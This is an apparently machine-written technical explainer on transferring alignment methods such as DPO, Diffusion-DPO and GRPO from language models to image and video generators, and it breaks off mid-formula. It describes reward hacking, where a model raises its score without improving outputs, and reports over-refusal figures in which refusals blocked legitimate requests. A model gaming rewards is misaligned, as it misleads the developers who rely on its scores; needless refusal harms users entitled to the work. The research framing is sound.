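# Which alignment techniques transfer between language models and image and video generators

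## How text, image and video generators work and where safeguards sit

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or video in response to a request. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of examples, so its outputs are fluent but vary in quality and decency as much as the examples do. Developers then try to correct this with further steps called alignment techniques, which tune the model towards outputs people prefer, stop it from producing harmful material, and mark its outputs as machine-made.

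Researchers usually invent an alignment technique for one modality (text, image or video) and later try it on another. Most of the work so far concerns text. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports, in a count dated January 2026, that 93.5% of the alignment studies it compared dealt with language models and 6.5% with diffusion models, which include many image generators. Whether a technique transfers depends on both what the model produces and how it produces it.

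### Writing one token at a time

Most chatbots are autoregressive models. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply x to a prompt c is therefore a product:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)

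If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the reply is their product, 0.09. The network can calculate all the token probabilities of a finished text in a single pass, so finding the exact likelihood of any reply, including one that a human wrote, takes very little compute. Much of preference tuning (further training that makes outputs people prefer more likely) relies on this, because the developer has to compare how likely an output was before tuning with how likely it is now.

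The same procedure can generate images. A separate network can divide a picture into small patches and replace each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which turns the picture into a sequence of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek built Janus-Pro, released in January 2025, this way, and it draws a 384-by-384-pixel image as 576 tokens. Janus-Pro is also a unified model, one network that both writes text and generates images. So is GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* describes as an "autoregressive omni model". When OpenAI switched on GPT-4o's image output, its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasted the model with the earlier DALL·E series, which used diffusion.

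### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an output over many small steps. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as reversing the deliberate corruption of real data during training. In training, the developer takes a clean image x₀, mixes in a known amount of noise to get xₜ, and has the network predict the noise. After enough examples at every noise level, the network can start from x_T, which is almost pure noise, and work back to a new image.

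Doing this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model from 2022, instead works in a latent space, on a compressed version of the image that a second network can expand again. Its first version compresses a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

Flow models also turn random noise into images, but the process is described slightly differently. The network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move each point so that the noise gradually takes on the distribution of real images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the denoising and flow descriptions share this velocity field, and that generating an image amounts to solving a differential equation along it. Solving it takes many small steps, so these models are slower than generators that map noise to an image in one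 step. For most questions about alignment, diffusion and flow models can be treated as one family.

Diffusion models can't compute the exact likelihood of a picture quickly, because it is a sum over the many noisy paths that could have led to that picture. Developers can solve the differential equation while tracking how it stretches and squeezes probability, which takes a lot of compute. Or they can estimate a bound on the likelihood by adding noise to the picture at random levels and measuring how well the network removes it. This takes less compute, but two estimates for the same picture will differ. In a latent model, the result applies only to the compressed version of the picture and leaves out whatever the network that expands it contributes.

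Denoising can also produce text. Tokens are categories, so they can't be made slightly noisy, and most current diffusion language models mask them instead. Lamba and colleagues describe LLaDA, a 2025 model that starts from a fully masked reply and predicts the hidden tokens in parallel over several rounds. Google released a model of this kind, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026) reports Google's claim that it is four times as fast as conventional language models. According to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, the model fills in text in blocks of 256 tokens and generates more than 1,100 tokens a second on one H100 chip.

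### Following the prompt

A chatbot reads the prompt with the same network that writes the reply. A typical image generator has a separate network, called a text encoder, that turns the prompt into a list of vectors, which the denoiser uses at each step. The first Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. Such an encoder produces vectors for any string and cannot decline a request, which affects where safeguards can go.

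Left to itself, a denoiser follows the prompt rather loosely. Developers strengthen the effect with classifier-free guidance. During training they blank out the prompt for a fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w × (ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅))

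Here ε(xₜ, c) is the noise that the network predicts given the prompt c, ε(xₜ, ∅) is its prediction with an empty prompt, and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula returns ε(xₜ, c) unchanged. Users of Stable Diffusion commonly set w near 7.5. Higher values give pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less, and very high values give garish ones. If a user replaces the empty prompt with an unwanted subject, the formula pushes the picture away from that subject.

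Guidance doubles the number of network runs. It also exaggerates the prompt's effect after training, so the images people see come from a different distribution than the one training produced. Tuning the network changes its predictions both with and without the prompt, and guidance can then magnify or mute the change. Guidance can also be used without denoising, as in DeepSeek's Janus models, which apply the same formula to the scores for the next image token.

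### What video adds

A video generator has to make many frames that are consistent with one another. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* documentation gives clips of 3 to 10 seconds at 24 frames a second, so the longest clip has 240 frames, and a face or a coat must stay the same through all of them. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced 15-second clips for the next version, or 360 frames at the same rate. According to Google's *Veo* report, the older Veo 3 treats the whole clip as one object and jointly denoises a latent that covers space and time and a second latent for the sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) model card lists consistency through edits and complex motion among the known limitations.

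Prices roughly indicate what it costs to generate images and video. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API* lists $0.034 for an image of about a thousand pixels a side from Nano Banana 2 Lite and $0.10 for a second of 720p video from Gemini Omni Flash. A ten-second clip therefore costs $1, about as much as 29 images. Video is much cheaper per frame, at under half a cent, but training or testing a model on motion requires more than a single frame. Nangia reports a 30% price cut since then. Techniques that need thousands of new samples are still more expensive for video than for images, and people comparing two clips have to watch both.

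### Scoring outputs and limiting drift

Several techniques need a number for how good an output is. A reward model supplies it: a network that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains the reward model r so that the gap between its scores predicts their choice. Liu and colleagues give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

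P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(c, a) − r(c, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2, the higher-scoring output should be preferred about 88% of the time. The calculation is the same for essays and photographs. ImageReward, one of the models that Lamba and colleagues review, was trained on human ratings of images, much as reward models for chatbots are trained on ratings of replies.

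A reward model is only a proxy, and a generator that chases its score too hard will find outputs that score well and look bad. Developers therefore charge the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p has moved from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = the average, over outputs x drawn from p, of log p(x) − log q(x)

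The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as p favours outputs that q makes rare. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT, the developer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the original.

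For an autoregressive model, the KL penalty is easy to estimate because both log-likelihoods come directly from the two networks. For a diffusion model, it is calculated step by step. When the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, every step is a draw from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. If the tuned and original models use the same spread σₜ, the KL divergence for that step is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σₜ². The average sum over all steps is at least as large as the drift in the finished images. The developer can therefore limit drift by penalising this sum, though this also penalises some changes to intermediate steps that don't affect the finished images.

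### Separating what a model makes from how it makes it

Most comparisons in the literature are between a chatbot and an image generator like Stable Diffusion. These differ in both what they produce (text or images) and how they generate it (token by token or by diffusion). When a technique works on one and fails on the other, we can't tell from the comparison which difference is responsible. Two less common kinds of model have the other combinations: diffusion language models and autoregressive image generators.

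| | Token by token | By removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A conventional chatbot, such as GPT-4o when it writes | LLaDA, a diffusion language model |
| Image | Janus-Pro | Stable Diffusion |

If a safeguard works in a chatbot but fails in Stable Diffusion, the failure could be tied to image output or to denoising. Testing the safeguard in Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, and LLaDA, which generates text by denoising, can help separate the two. The failure is tied to image output if the safeguard also fails in Janus-Pro but works in LLaDA, and to denoising if the results are reversed.

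When researchers tuned LLaDA, a diffusion language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, they had only a noisy estimate of how likely each reply was, a problem familiar from image models. For the next version, LLaDA 1.5, they had to devise a way of allocating their random samples so that the noise did not overwhelm the training signal. The output was plain text, so the modality cannot have caused the problem. Lamba and colleagues conclude that preference tuning does transfer, but that each family of generators needs estimators suited to its own way of sampling.

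The comparison is seldom this simple, because models in different cells of the table also differ in size, training data and how they process a prompt. Some failures may also occur only when a particular type of output is combined with a particular procedure. Testing one model per cell therefore gives only weak evidence about the cause, and testing several would give stronger evidence.

The leading commercial products are even harder to place in the table, because their makers have mostly stopped publishing their methods. Veo 3 uses latent diffusion, and Google DeepMind (2026) states that Veo 3.1 Lite, released in April 2026, is based on Veo 3. OpenAI said that GPT-4o generates images autoregressively. A year later, it would not say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, tokens or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT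 Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) does not name a method either.

Google discloses about as little about its newer systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card, for the generator better known as Nano Banana 2, gives the architecture only as "based on Gemini 3 Flash", and *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* lists an "undisclosed rendering model". The company describes Gemini Omni Flash as "transformer-based", but a transformer can either generate tokens or denoise, as the one in Veo 3 does. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* page advertises video and text output from a single model, which doesn't identify the method either, because one network can write by tokens and draw by denoising. Controlled comparisons therefore have to use open models such as the ones in the table, and what they imply for the most widely used products is partly guesswork.

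### The layers around a deployed model

A company that offers a generator to the public can intervene at five points. It can filter the training data, and it can adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model declines certain requests or cannot fulfil them. It can have a language model read each request and decide whether to pass it on, and run a separate filter over the prompt. Finally, it can check the output with a classifier before the user sees it. Many companies also add a watermark, a hidden signal that lets a detector recognise the output later but does not block it.

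A text chatbot and an image service can share any component that processes the request as text. When GPT-4o's image generation launched in ChatGPT, the chat model could refuse to start the image generator, just as it could refuse to answer a question. Prompt filters carry over with modest changes, although an image service must also inspect the pictures that users upload for editing. The idea of filtering training data also carries over, but the filters must recognise different things. Google removed unsafe captions from Veo's training set and screened the videos separately.

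The overlap with language models ends at the network that generates the image. A chatbot can learn to refuse because a refusal is text, but Stable Diffusion can only generate a different image. Output classifiers also need rebuilding, because they have to assess words and pictures together. Google gives the example of the caption "image of a pig", which is harmless alone but degrading beside a video of a person from a marginalised group. It also describes a user who innocently asks for a video of a civil conflict and receives gore, which a prompt filter would be unlikely to prevent.

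OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4o's image generation show how the layers interact. OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get round the rules. With only the prompt and output filters on, 95.5% of outcomes were safe and the system fulfilled 94.1% of the requests it should have fulfilled. Adding the chat model's refusals raised safety by only 1.6 points, to 97.1%, and cut the share of legitimate requests fulfilled by 8.5 points, to 85.6%. On prompts modelled on everyday use, the refusals barely changed either measure, with safety rising from 92.9% to 93.2%.

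OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests of a prompt filter and an image classifier, separately and together. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images and counted what each layer would have caught, in effect with blocking switched off. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the images broke the rules. The image classifier detected 87.3% of those and the prompt filter 77.2%. Together they detected 96.1%, so they caught many of the same images. In "thinking" mode, where a language model reasons about the request first, only 6.7% of images broke the rules. OpenAI credits this to training that model to turn a bad request into an acceptable one. But the classifier and prompt filter together caught only 87.5% of those images, and the prompt filter alone caught under half, probably because the language model had already dealt with the easy cases and the remaining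 requests looked innocent. The final share of safe outcomes was nearly the same, at 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode.

The total share of unsafe images that an image service stops shows little about the image model itself. In OpenAI's tests of the larger ChatGPT Images 2.5 model, 87.7% of prompts for hateful imagery led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked most of the rest. For sexual imagery, 10.4% of prompts led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked 89.1%. In both categories, about half a percent or less got through. Comparing a chatbot's refusal rate with an image service's block rate may therefore mean comparing the chatbot's weights with the image service's filters. Anyone can download the weights of a model like Stable Diffusion and run it without the filters, so only the training data and the weights still offer protection.

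### Three questions for any transfer

When developers apply a technique to a new kind of generator, they need to establish whether its objective, the formula or rule behind it, still makes sense for the new output. They also need to determine what to rebuild around it, whether that is the data, the likelihood estimate or the classifier, and whether the failures known from the original setting return.

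OpenAI's handling of biological risk shows, on a small scale, how a text safeguard can be adapted for images. When the company tested Images 2.0, an outside expert found that some of its infographics were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI already had a policy and a monitoring system for such information in text. The objective stayed the same, because a diagram can convey the same instructions as text, but the company had to write an image-specific version of the policy, apply it with a monitor that can read pictures, and assemble 772 test images. By Images 2.5, it had also reused its language-model tests of dangerous knowledge. It had the generator draw its reasoning and answer as a picture, then graded only the answer. OpenAI reports that the image monitor's precision (how often its alarms are right) and recall (how much it catches) are "comparable"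 to those of the text systems, but it gives neither figure and does not say whether the image and text systems miss the same things.

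## Learning from preferred and rejected outputs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generative model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of RLHF. Unlike RLHF, it doesn't require a separate reward model or newly generated replies.

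### The loss for text

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, in which β sets the strength of the KL penalty. For any reward r, mathematicians can write down the model that maximises this objective:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) × exp(r(c, x) / β) / Z(c)

Here p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before tuning, and Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(c) would mean summing over every possible reply. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the model:

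r(c, x) = β log [p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + β log Z(c)

The Bradley-Terry model predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(c) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, p, in the place of p* and penalise it for each human choice that it fails to predict. For a preferred reply x⁺ and a rejected reply x⁻, the loss is:

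L = −log σ( β log [p(x⁺ | c) / p_ref(x⁺ | c)] − β log [p(x⁻ | c) / p_ref(x⁻ | c)] )

Each log ratio measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since tuning began. The function σ turns the difference between the two log ratios into a predicted probability that people choose x⁺. With a large β, a small shift away from the reference model is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays close to where it started.

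Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1.

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected reply down. The push is close to its strongest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks toward zero as the model favors the preferred reply by a wider margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO with the weighting controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and it matched or beat RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

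### From replies to pictures

The loss contains four log-probabilities, one for each of two outputs under each of two models. These take little computation with language models, but *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on tuning image models with ranked lists, calls the log ratio intractable for diffusion models. Lai and colleagues point out that, besides the compute needed for the calculation itself, the developer would have to send the training signal back through the whole denoising run, where it can vanish or explode.

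In 2023 Bram Wallace and colleagues published a workaround called Diffusion-DPO. They began by replacing the finished image with the whole denoising path, from pure noise x_T to the clean image x₀. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, much as the probability of a reply is a product of token probabilities. Both models start from the same noise, so the log ratio for a path is a sum over its steps:

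log [p(path | c) / p_ref(path | c)] = Σₜ log [p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

Each term is now easy to calculate, but there are hundreds or more. The dataset also contains only finished images, so the loss has to average over all the paths that could have led to each one.

Jensen's inequality removes most of this work. The function −log σ curves upwards, and for such a function the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. The average of −2 and 2 is 0, for example, where −log σ gives 0.693, while the average of its values at −2 and 2 is 1.127. The developer can therefore move the averaging outside the function and obtain an upper bound on the loss. Write Δₜ for the log ratio of the preferred image at step t minus that of the rejected image. Then:

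−log σ(β Σₜ Δₜ) ≤ the average over t of −log σ(β T Δₜ)

Training can now pick one step at random for each pair. Reducing the right-hand side also limits the left-hand side, although the bound may be loose.

Nobody can efficiently sample the paths by which the model would have reached a given image. Liu and colleagues explain that Wallace's team instead used the forward process, which adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training. This is an approximation, so the final formula no longer strictly bounds the original loss.

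The forward process also makes the right answer known at each step, because the developer knows exactly what noise ε went in. Comparing the step probabilities then comes down to comparing how well the two networks predict that noise. For a noised image xₜ, define the relative error:

d(x) = ½‖ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε‖² − ½‖ε_ref(xₜ, c) − ε‖²

The network in training predicts ε_θ and the frozen reference network predicts ε_ref. A negative d means that tuning has made the model better at denoising this image, and a positive d means that it has made it worse. The loss becomes:

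L = −log σ( −β [d(x⁺) − d(x⁻)] )

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that β here also absorbs the number of steps T and a weighting for the noise level. β values for images and text are therefore on different scales.

Each training step now runs both networks on both noised images and generates no new images. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to both images, so that an unusually easy or hard noise sample affects both sides of the comparison. For flow models, only the target changes, from the noise to the velocity. *Linear-DPO* (2026), which proposes a successor to Diffusion-DPO, includes Diffusion-DPO on the flow model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium among its baselines. The logic of DPO's objective thus carried over to images, but Wallace's team had to rebuild the likelihood estimate.

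### What Diffusion-DPO achieved

Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices that web application users made between generated images. *ToPO* (2026) prepares the second version of this dataset in the same way, dropping the roughly 12% of comparisons that ended in a tie, which leaves 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. Human judges preferred the tuned SDXL to the original in about 70% of comparisons on one set of test prompts and about 65% on another. Liu and colleagues cite Stability AI's later use of the method on Stable Diffusion 3 as evidence that preference tuning had become a normal part of building an image model.

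Results on automatic scores are more modest. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored several models with ImageReward and with PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic. Diffusion-DPO barely changed SDXL's PickScore, from 0.2290 to 0.2288, but raised its ImageReward score from 0.905 to 1.016.

They also tested a much simpler method, in which they continued ordinary training on the preferred images and discarded the rejected ones. This clearly beat Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 but made SDXL worse than the original model on both scores. A likely reason is that many of the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are better than what SD 1.5 produces but no better than what SDXL produces, so SDXL has little to gain from imitating them. Comparing them with rejected images is still informative, because it indicates which of two imperfect images is closer to what people want.

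### When both outputs become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected output. Fu and colleagues tracked the relative errors on both while tuning SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap widened as intended, but the network became much worse at denoising the rejected images and somewhat worse at denoising the preferred ones. With prolonged training, its images developed saturation and texture artifacts, and its automatic scores rose early and then levelled off or declined.

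The loss can fall even when the preferred image becomes less likely by the model's own estimate. For example, if β is 50 and tuning raises the relative error by 0.01 on the preferred image and by 0.05 on the rejected one, the difference is −0.04. Multiplying this by −β gives 2, and −log σ(2) is 0.127, down from 0.693 before tuning. The loss would be the same if tuning had lowered the relative error by 0.04 on the preferred image and left it unchanged on the rejected one.

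The text version has the same gap. In the earlier example, the loss fell to 0.626 when the preferred reply's probability doubled and the rejected one's halved. The loss would fall to the same value if the preferred reply's probability halved and the rejected one's dropped to an eighth of its original value.

Training a model to prefer one output to another can make the preferred output less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even when a language model is trained on a single prompt that calls for a one-word answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes"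 fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after tuning and finds that preferred responses also become less likely on test data, not only on the training examples.

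Researchers disagree about how much a falling likelihood matters in itself. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers usually fine-tune a language model on the preferred replies before DPO begins. The reference model therefore already gives those replies a high probability, and almost any movement away from it will lower that probability. In their summarisation experiments, quality rose at first as the likelihood of preferred replies fell, and dropped only after a certain point. With a loose limit on drift from the reference model, quality peaked after a quarter of the training data. The pattern resembles reward hacking under reinforcement learning, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

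This defence is weaker for images. Fu and colleagues started from the released SD 1.5 and SDXL, which had not been fine-tuned on the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic. The models could still improve at denoising those images, and simply training SD 1.5 on them did improve its scores. A rise in the error on them is therefore more likely to be real damage.

The failure occurs in both the chatbots and SD 1.5, which differ in modality and method of generation. The arithmetic above also depends only on the loss, so neither modality nor method of generation seems to be the cause.

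### Keeping the preferred output safe

For text, Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose replies look alike to the model. They add up the internal vectors that the network computes at each position of a reply, which gives a vector s⁺ for the preferred reply and s⁻ for the rejected one, and calculate a score:

CHES = s⁺ · s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖²

The score is high when the two vectors point the same way and the rejected one is long. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals in the experiment. This filtering worked better than the more common remedy of adding a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred reply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence from which DPO is derived with other measures of drift.

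Fu and colleagues keep every image pair and weaken the rejected half when it would do harm. Their method, SDPO, starts from a simplified objective, d(x⁺) − λ d(x⁻), where λ sets the weight of the rejected image and equals 1 in ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which a change to the network's weights raises each error fastest. A training step of size η changes the weights by −η(g⁺ − λg⁻). To a first approximation, the error on the preferred image then changes by:

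−η(‖g⁺‖² − λ g⁺ · g⁻)

If g⁺ · g⁻ is zero or negative, this change can't be positive, and any λ is safe. If it is positive, raising the error on the rejected image also tends to raise it on the preferred one. The preferred image is then safe only if:

λ ≤ ‖g⁺‖² / (g⁺ · g⁻)

Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 1 and g⁺ · g⁻ is 2. At λ = 1, the error on the preferred image rises by η. At λ = 0.5, it stays the same, so the cap on λ is 0.5.

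This condition has the same form as the CHES score. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO harms the preferred image when g⁺ · g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖², and CHES is positive when s⁺ · s⁻ exceeds ‖s⁺‖². The vectors differ, but in both cases the problem is a rejected output that overlaps too much with the preferred one. Razin's team removes such pairs before training, whereas SDPO recalculates the cap at every step.

Calculating the cap from the full gradients lengthened training by about 72%. Fu and colleagues therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, which are its errors in predicting the noise, and these add almost no time. The shortcut is inexact, so they multiply the cap by 1 − μ, where μ is a safety margin, and never let λ exceed 1. They set μ to 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 and to 0.6 on SDXL. At 0.9, the rejected image gets at most a tenth of the weight that the formula would allow.

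The results below are from their tests on one set of prompts.

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2088 | −0.047 | 0.2290 | 0.905 |
| Preferred images only | 0.2168 | 0.662 | 0.2228 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.171 | 0.2288 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.621 | 0.2308 | 1.033 |

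On SD 1.5, SDPO greatly improves on Diffusion-DPO but only about equals training on the preferred images alone, which is less surprising given how little weight the rejected images keep at μ = 0.9. SDXL is the better test because training on the preferred images alone fails there, while SDPO still scores highest, though by a small margin. Fu and colleagues also tuned Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Its score on one editing benchmark rose from 4.00 to 4.01 with ordinary DPO and to 4.11 with SDPO.

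All of these measurements are automatic, and PickScore is built from the same preference dataset as the training data. Human judges might see smaller differences or none. The safeguard holds only for small steps, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens where the loss function curves sharply.

DPOP, a method from language models, protects the preferred output whenever its likelihood falls below its likelihood under the reference model. On SD 1.5, it raised ImageReward from Diffusion-DPO's 0.171 to 0.374, while SDPO reached 0.621. The method carried over to image generation, but it gave less than half of SDPO's improvement.

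Li and colleagues instead attribute Diffusion-DPO's weakness to the form of KL divergence it minimises, which penalises a model for missing anything people like. They argue that the model therefore spreads itself over many acceptable images instead of concentrating on the best. Their method, DMPO, reverses the direction of the divergence, and in their own tests it had the best PickScore in every comparison. When Fu and colleagues reimplemented it on SD 1.5, it beat the original model in 66.9% of automatic comparisons on average, against 66.8% for Diffusion-DPO. Adding SDPO, which protects the preferred image, raised DMPO to 78.0% and Diffusion-DPO to 77.3%, so in that setting this protection mattered far more than the choice of divergence.

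### Models that draw in a few steps

Many image services need to generate images faster than a fifty-step sampler allows. Developers can speed up a diffusion model by distilling it, which means training a copy to reach a similar image in one to eight large steps. Diffusion-DPO fits these copies poorly because its loss measures how well a model predicts noise, whereas a distilled model is trained to make large jumps towards a finished image.

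Patel, Fang and colleagues gave evidence of this in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (ICLR machine-learning conference, 2026). They used preference objectives to stop distilled models from depicting particular people or nudity. Objectives based on noise errors removed these concepts only weakly. An error measure that matched the models' large steps removed more and preserved their other abilities as well or better. Tuning for general taste may suffer less, but it would rely on the same mismatched signal.

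One solution is to tune the slow model first and distil it afterwards, as Stability AI did for the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3. *Flash-DMD* (2025) instead tunes a four-step model directly. It generates several candidates at each step and ranks them with a reward model that can score half-finished images. It combines the preference loss with the distillation loss to keep training stable.

*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original DPO loss and estimates its probabilities from generated images. For each training pair, it draws 12 images from the model in training and 12 from the frozen reference, which is practical when the generator is fast. A separate network converts each image into a list of features. The more samples lie close to the preferred or rejected image in these features, the higher that image's estimated probability. The calculation doesn't involve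 noise errors or denoising paths, so it works for any generator that is fast enough to sample from during training.

Lee and colleagues prove that their loss approaches the true DPO loss as the number of samples grows without limit. Twelve samples are very far from that limit for data as complex as images, so in practice the method may work mainly by pulling samples towards preferred images and away from rejected ones. Doubling the number to 24 barely changed the results. In a human study with 80 prompts, the method raised the average ratings of images from the fast model SDXL-Turbo from 3.68 to 4.20 for matching the prompt and from 3.15 to 3.86 for visual appeal. The better of two rival methods for few-step models reached 3.77 and 3.29.

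## Reinforcement learning on a reward score and how models game it

DPO trains on comparisons that people made earlier. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new outputs during training, each output gets a reward score, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from a program that checks something specific, such as the number of cups in a picture. Reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without making its outputs any better, occurs in text, images and video.

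### Scoring outputs in groups

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 to train language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of outputs. GRPO turns the reward rᵢ of each output into an advantage, which measures how far it is above or below the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

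Suppose four outputs get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.283, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first output more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO modifies, needs a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead.

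The size of each update depends on a ratio ρ, the probability of an output under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. GRPO maximises the average of:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a good output more than 20% more likely brings no further gain. Clipping limits each update, while the KL penalty limits the total drift from the original model.

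Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences in reward. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 produce the same advantages as the group above, although the gaps are twenty times smaller. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They point out that reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, so GRPO can train on noise or on a slight bias in the reward model.

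The proposed remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's share of wins as its reward. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages produce updates about as large as before, so any benefit must come from the comparisons being more reliable than separate scores.

### Rebuilding GRPO for denoising

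GRPO needs the probability of each output, which takes a lot of computation for a flow model. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the research on tuning flow models with new samples as an attempt to solve this problem. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to adapt GRPO to flow models.

They treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model receives the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image, and outputs a slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image gets a reward, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every step. The ratio ρ now compares the probabilities of single steps, much as Diffusion-DPO broke an image's probability into steps.

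The usual sampler for a flow model is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. Its steps have no useful probabilities to compare, and the model explores few alternatives. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step, along with a correction:

dx = [v + (σₜ² / 2t) × (xₜ + (1 − t)v)] dt + σₜ dw

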